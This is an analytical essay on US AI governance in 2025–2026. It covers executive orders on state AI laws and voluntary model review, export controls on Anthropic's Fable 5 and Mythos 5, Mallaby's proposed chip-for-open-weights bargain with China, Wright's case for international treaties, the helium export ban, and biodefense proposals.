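One way to reduce the conflict is to give the government the power to block the release of a dangerous model without also giving it unrestricted power to use that model. Congress could let a regulator block releases and separately limit what the military may do with AI. But after *Slaughter*, the president can fire the heads of many regulatory commissions, and Goldsmith thinks the president's legal interpretations bind the rest of the executive branch. An agency created to restrain AI companies might therefore do little to restrain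 the president.

New legislation would also address only part of the problem. In May, Goldsmith worried that existing law doesn't cover some harmful uses, such as new kinds of surveillance, and Congress could fix that by passing a statute. But he had worried in February that the administration would misread existing law, and it could misread a new statute too. He proposed no solution to this in the conversation, calling the whole subject a "horrible calculus of trade-offs."

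### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state laws regulating AI. He wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard — not 50 discordant state ones," as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) quoted him. The order did not itself invalidate any state law, as Baker Botts noted. Trump instead told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

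- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general set it up on January 9, 2026.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department was to decide which states could still receive certain federal broadband funds, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to discretionary grants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.
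- **Disclosure rules.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state requirements.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when a state law forces AI developers to deceive people.

The consumer protection theory is the least intuitive. The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, which targets discrimination by algorithms (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Suppose a hiring model rejects more applicants from one racial group and its developer adjusts the scores to comply with the state law. On the administration's theory, the original scores were "truthful outputs," so the state has forced the developer to produce false ones, and federal law against deceptive practices should override the state law. ZwillGen pointed out that this reversed earlier FTC guidance, which had treated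 biased algorithms as a legal risk for companies. The theory assumes that the original scores were accurate, which people alleging discrimination often dispute.

Each of these measures needs a legal basis beyond the order. An FCC standard could preempt state law only if Congress has given the commission power over the subject, and the commission's main powers concern communications by wire and radio. An agency can withhold a grant only if a statute lets it impose the condition. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

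The task force could argue that some state AI laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down some state laws that discriminate against or heavily burden interstate commerce, even when Congress has not acted. AI companies sell the same models nationwide, so a strict law in one large state can affect customers everywhere. But Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* described the order as at odds with how the doctrine has evolved. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sold in the state, even though the rules mostly affected farmers elsewhere. A state could make a similar defense of an AI law that treats local and outside companies alike.

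The order could still work even if no court upholds it, and Goldsmith has made a similar point about the pressure on law firms and universities. A legislature that depends on federal broadband money might drop a bill rather than wait for a ruling.

The Executive Functions Roundup briefly summarized the order the next day. For commentary, it cited an article in *The Atlantic* by Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator and President Obama's defense secretary. Hagel argued that weakening "the few guardrails that exist" would not secure American leadership in AI. This is an objection to the policy and does not settle whether the order's methods are legal.

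A later Executive Functions Roundup covered a related effort by the Justice Department to end a private lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI in Mississippi under the Clean Air Act. The department tried to intervene and have the case dismissed, arguing that only the executive branch may enforce federal law. Steve Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor, called this "a dangerous new constitutional claim" because Congress had expressly authorized private suits under the act. The argument resembles the unitary executive theory but goes further, since it would give the president control over private plaintiffs as well as his own officials.

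### Voluntary review and the Fable 5 restrictions

Trump signed his next major AI order on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). The order encourages developers of the most capable models to give the government and "trusted partners" early access before release, so that they can find and fix software vulnerabilities. Agencies had until August 1 to design this voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order expressly disclaims any intent to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance system.

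This order invites developers to cooperate, which requires much less legal authority than commanding them, so it is easier to defend than the December order. It also gives the government less control because developers can decline, and the public has to rely on officials and companies to decide how much testing is enough. The Executive Functions Roundup included a similar critique by law professor J. Benton Heath, who argued that the order reflected the administration's broader reliance on executive discretion and industry self-regulation.

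Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

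The legality of the letter depends partly on what counts as an export. Sending a model's files to a company in France plainly resembles shipping a product. But when someone in France types a question to a model running in the United States, only the answer crosses the border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treated it as unsettled whether that exchange is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The June 2 order doesn't resolve the question, because it declines to create a new licensing system but leaves the Commerce Department's existing export powers in place.

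*Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the government removed the controls on Fable around the end of June. The episode partly supports Goldsmith's prediction, because six weeks after he made it, the government had taken a leading model off the market without owning it or passing a new law. But officials did this through a secret letter to one company and reversed it within three weeks, which is far from a lasting system of control. The two June measures also fit his view that both domestic and foreign threats were driving policy, since the order concerned the security of American infrastructure and the letter concerned foreigners' access. The letter is weaker evidence of motive, because officials may have used export law only because it was the quickest tool available.

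Searches of the newsletter found only Roundup items on the December and June orders and nothing on the Fable 5 restrictions, so Goldsmith's and Bauer's views on the legality of all three are unclear.

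## Whether treaties and export bans can contain dangerous AI

The US government can force an American model off the market, as it did with Fable 5, but it can't do the same to a Chinese lab's model or to one that people have already downloaded. Goldsmith discussed this problem with four guests in 2026. Mallaby proposed a bargain with China, Robert Wright wanted much broader international cooperation, Catherine Grace Katz described an earlier attempt to keep a sensitive technology from a rival, and Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall focused on withstanding biological attacks. Goldsmith took the dangers seriously but doubted most of the remedies.

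### Mallaby's bargain with China

In his May conversation with Goldsmith, Mallaby distinguished between two groups that might misuse powerful AI, the Chinese government on one hand and terrorists, criminals and rogue states on the other. During the Cold War, the United States relied on deterrence against the Soviet Union. Deterrence works badly against a terrorist with a stolen bomb, so governments also tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Mallaby thinks American AI policy needs to pay more attention to the second group. The Biden administration's 2022 controls on semiconductor exports addressed only China.

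Chinese companies currently release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If such a model could help criminals empty bank accounts, nobody could recall it. Mallaby's proposal has four steps:

1. The United States eases its restrictions on selling chips to China.
2. China stops releasing open-weight models.
3. Governments keep track of the large computing clusters that can train powerful models, so that they know what each one is training.
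4. Other countries get access to advanced models if they accept the same safety rules, including monitored clusters and no open-weight releases.

Mallaby based this plan on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In his account, the treaty required countries that wanted civilian nuclear power to comply with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tracks nuclear material so that countries can't secretly turn it into weapons. In the AI version, Kenya could adapt an advanced model to Swahili and its own culture, and in return would let others see what its computing clusters were doing. Cullen O'Keefe described a similar plan, "Chips for Peace," on a Lawfare podcast. He modeled it on Atoms for Peace, the earlier American-led bargain on nuclear energy, and said he was mostly assembling existing ideas.

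The bargain would have to bind American companies too. Mallaby said Meta could release a dangerous open-weight model, and that Google DeepMind already releases models that Hassabis's own analysis implies are dangerous. A president would therefore need legal authority to stop domestic companies from publishing their models, which the voluntary June order doesn't provide. The fourth step could also conflict with American policy. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models, so it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

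### The value of a six-month lead

Mallaby originally supported the chip controls but changed his mind because America's lead over China shrank under both Biden and Trump, to perhaps two to six months. Goldsmith replied that he had always understood the goal as slowing China down, and he couldn't see how removing the controls would help the United States stay ahead. Mallaby accepted that the controls slow China, so the remaining question was whether a delay of a few months justifies their drawbacks.

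The value of a lead over China depends on what the United States would do with the time. Mallaby himself raised the possibility that, if the United States had a model like Mythos six months before China, it could find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before China could exploit them. Goldsmith added that the United States could also use those months to compromise Chinese systems. A lead matters less for slower military uses such as drone swarms, because China could wait until it had nearly caught up before invading Taiwan. Mallaby called the argument "finely balanced."

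A shrinking lead doesn't show that the controls failed, since it might have shrunk faster without them. Mallaby's better argument is that the controls make it harder to get China's help in keeping dangerous models away from criminals. But that is true only if China would close its models in exchange for chips, and he offered no evidence that it would. The United States would also have trouble enforcing the exchange. It couldn't take back chips it had already sold if China started releasing open-weight models again, although it could sell them in stages.

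### Goldsmith's objections and the reply about chips

Goldsmith doubted that the nuclear treaty had been much of a success, because some countries never joined and developed weapons anyway. Yet its central rule is fairly simple, and people broadly know what a nuclear weapon is. An AI agreement might have to cover chips, data, data centers, technical know-how and the models themselves. Almost all of these are dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as harmful or military ones. Inspectors would also have to reach deep into private companies in both countries.

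Even if China and the United States kept their promises to each other, Goldsmith didn't understand how they would restrain everyone else. He also questioned whether closing open-weight models would keep dangerous AI from criminals, who might steal a closed one. Mallaby himself mentioned a hack involving Mythos. Goldsmith found it "inconceivable" that such a treaty or organization would arrive in the foreseeable future, given how quickly AI was becoming dangerous.

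Mallaby thought this was defeatist, given what criminals might do. He argued that the United States could manage the problem by controlling how chips are made and how they are used in large clusters. Most clusters are in the United States, and those elsewhere mostly depend on American chips or equipment. He expected ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing circuits onto chips, to comply with American pressure too. AI companies in allied countries also want American customers and investors. Only China could plausibly build a separate supply chain, so an agreement between the United States and China could reach almost everyone. Goldsmith called that "a fair answer."

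It addresses enforcement well, since regulators could watch a few suppliers and clusters instead of every user. It helps less with the shortage of time, and not at all with models already in circulation, which people can run on far less hardware than it took to train them. Mallaby's two claims about chips are also in tension. China has less reason to give anything up for American chips if it can build its own supply chain, and if it can't, the existing controls may be more useful than he thinks.

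*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued in November that limits on developing and deploying the most advanced AI can be verified, reported and independently audited, a more hopeful view of inspection than Goldsmith's. If that is right, inspecting companies is a solvable technical problem. An agreement with China would still require each government to trust audits of the other's companies, and an American lab would probably accept an American auditor much sooner than a Chinese one.

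### Wright on international governance

Wright, who has written several books on evolution and human behavior, spoke to Goldsmith in June 2026 about his book *The God Test*. He argued that AI requires international governance because a biological weapon or cyberattack that AI makes possible in one country can harm people in another. He also argued that national rules are politically fragile because AI companies can always reply that China will win if anyone slows them down. Wright would start with the United States and China, and he wants to keep power as decentralized as possible because AI is a strong tool for surveillance.

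Wright also worries about the race itself, because a country that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might attack first. Goldsmith doubted that the United States would use such a system to overthrow the Chinese government, since a revolution in China would be a disaster for the world economy. Wright answered that the danger comes from Beijing's fear, whether or not it is justified. He said many people in Washington have a similar fear about China, with very little evidence.

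Goldsmith's main cautionary example was the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty he called a failure. Inspection is extremely hard because the treaty has to cover dual-use work in companies and universities. Countries also struggle to agree on terms when some have more to lose than others. Goldsmith considered this one of the easiest problems in Wright's book, and said there were "like 50 things like that" to solve. He said this kind of cooperation takes decades to build, and "we don't have decades."

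Wright replied that the text of the Biological Weapons Convention has no enforcement mechanism, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for sanctions. So the biological treaty's record doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail. But governments would have to agree to the stronger terms, and the difficulties Goldsmith listed give them reasons to refuse.

Wright said that a huge training cluster is fairly easy to spot, so a pause in training major new models is "probably the easiest verification case you can imagine." Other rules, he said, might need much closer inspection. This supports the cluster-tracking part of Mallaby's plan. But finding a data center doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would still need some access to the company.

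Some of the missing information could come from ordinary contact, which Wright called "organic transparency." Scientists have drinks after conferences and business people visit each other's companies, so each side learns roughly what the other is doing. He hoped a shared fear of AI might make China feel more like an ally. Goldsmith pointed out that America's Cold War allies had stronger reasons to cooperate, since the United States paid much of the cost and protected them militarily. A worldwide AI agreement would have to satisfy about 190 countries without that help.

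Wright also thinks governments will need to overcome tribal thinking, especially attribution error. People tend to blame a friend's bad behavior on circumstances and dismiss an enemy's good behavior as a pose. An American official with this bias might treat a sincere offer from China to close its open-weight models as a trick. Goldsmith asked whether Wright expected Xi Jinping and Trump to change in this way. Wright said it would probably take a broader movement, perhaps including people who learn to resist flattery from AI and become harder for politicians to manipulate.

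Goldsmith agreed that tribalism is an obstacle but found this solution implausible when nationalism is rising and time is short. He said the book had made him "much more pessimistic." He could imagine stronger informal controls in a few areas of severe danger, a position closer to Mallaby's limited bargain than to Wright's larger ambitions.

Wright's best evidence is how quickly governments had begun to act. Within a few months, the United States had started talking to China about misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, and had created a voluntary system for reviewing models. Wright credited both steps to Mythos, which had alarmed officials without causing a disaster. Anthropic had also raised the possibility of a global pause.

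Later events only partly supported him. *Politicians to Humanity* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in September Amodei wrote an essay calling on the industry to slow improvements in AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed it, but politicians said not yet. Fear had changed what executives said in public, but an enforceable pause needs governments.

Near the end, Wright asked whether his book had inflated the threat, and Goldsmith said it hadn't, so he evidently doubts treaties for reasons other than complacency. His agreement is weak evidence about the threat itself, because he had worried about AI safety long before he read the book.

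### The American ban on helium exports

On October 12, Goldsmith discussed a past U.S. export ban with Katz, who had written a book about the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned over New Jersey in 1937. Bauer and Goldsmith wrote in their summary that a 1925 American ban on helium exports had required German airships to use flammable hydrogen. Takshashila Institution's *US helium export ban and the Hindenburg disaster* (2025) instead places the ban in a 1927 law, while The New Atlantis dates the federal helium reserve to 1925.

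The U.S. ban on helium exports didn't stop Germany from building airships. After Hitler took power, the Nazis nationalized the zeppelin industry and put party loyalists in charge, according to The Wolfsonian–FIU (2021), a museum. They used the airships for propaganda, and the Hindenburg crossed the Atlantic 20 times in a year. The fire that destroyed it on May 6, 1937 killed 36 people, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Zeppelins Are on the Rise Again*. Congress later relaxed the ban, but Americans still argued over whether to sell helium to Germany. The United States refused, according to The American Conservative's *How Crony Capitalism Killed the Zeppelin*.

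The main warning for AI policy is that a rival denied one input may use a more dangerous substitute, and that the resulting accident can happen in the United States. A Chinese company without the best chips might similarly cut back on safety testing to keep up. This is speculative, but competition may already have had that effect on an American company. Wright told Goldsmith that OpenAI had moved up a release after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had shown that OpenAI skipped some of its usual procedures.

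The helium export ban helps explain why the Hindenburg carried hydrogen, but it doesn't show that airships would have survived as a business if Germany had been able to buy helium. Three American airships filled with helium crashed in 1925, 1933 and 1935, Smithsonian Magazine (2024) noted. Airplanes were also becoming faster and cheaper.

Helium was also the safer gas, so withholding it made German airships more dangerous. Chips don't make AI safer in the same way. A closer comparison would be withholding a model that helps foreign hospitals or banks find weaknesses in their software. The restriction might keep the model from attackers, but it would also leave the hospitals and banks with worse tools for defending themselves.

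Helium is a physical substance that the government can store and count, but someone who steals a model's parameters can copy them almost for free. Sherman (2026) observed in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. The helium case is therefore more relevant to chips than to the Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those restrictions also hurt Americans, since both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

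The later dispute over helium sales may be the most useful part of the history for judging Mallaby's plan. After Congress relaxed the ban, officials had to decide whether to trust a particular buyer with a technology that had civilian uses. They would face the same decision about Chinese companies if chip controls were eased.

### Preparing for biological attacks

Sherwood-Randall's proposals depend less on other governments. She told Goldsmith on August 31 that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop and that the United States isn't ready. Her report, *Deterrence by Resilience*, recommends preventing attacks where possible and making the rest less attractive by preparing to detect, trace and recover from them. Its main proposals are:

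- **Early warning.** A nationwide system would build on the wastewater monitoring that began during COVID and would look for unfamiliar pathogens as well as known ones.
- **Rapid attribution.** Analysts would combine health data with intelligence to find out who was responsible.
- **A National Institute for Bioresilience.** This federally funded partnership with industry would have its own computing power and a secure facility for examining sensitive biological models.
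- **Preparation with industry.** The government would set up something like Operation Warp Speed, its COVID vaccine program, before a crisis.

Attribution matters because a government is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to identify it and retaliate. That threat deters individuals less, so Sherwood-Randall also strongly emphasizes response. She wants rules for testing AI models before release, monitoring them afterward and reporting incidents. She said the large AI companies her team consulted want such guidelines so that they know what the government expects. The government could also offer them contracts, protection from some liability and access to its testing facilities.

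Goldsmith's biggest doubt was whether Congress would act. He thought it would do so only if a president made the program a national priority, and he didn't expect that from the current administration, or from any administration until people took the threat much more seriously. Sherwood-Randall agreed the obstacles were real. She would accept several smaller bills if Congress couldn't pass a comprehensive one, but she said the program deters attackers only if all its parts are in place. A partial version could still be worthwhile, since early warning would also help with natural outbreaks and accidents.

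She also wants the United States to help other countries prepare and to work with adversaries on limits for the most dangerous biological tools. She finds hope in the program that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar created to reduce the danger of loose nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse. The program shows that former enemies can cooperate quickly on a frightening technology. But the Soviet successor states were in crisis and needed help, which gave the United States an advantage it doesn't have with China.

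Goldsmith also worried that finding individuals who might build a weapon would require a government "massively more empowered" to monitor people and companies. Sherwood-Randall replied that early warning needs only anonymous data about communities. For anything more intrusive, she would rely on the privacy safeguards the government developed for counterterrorism. Those safeguards depend heavily on officials obeying legal limits, and in February Goldsmith had explained why he didn't trust this administration to do that.
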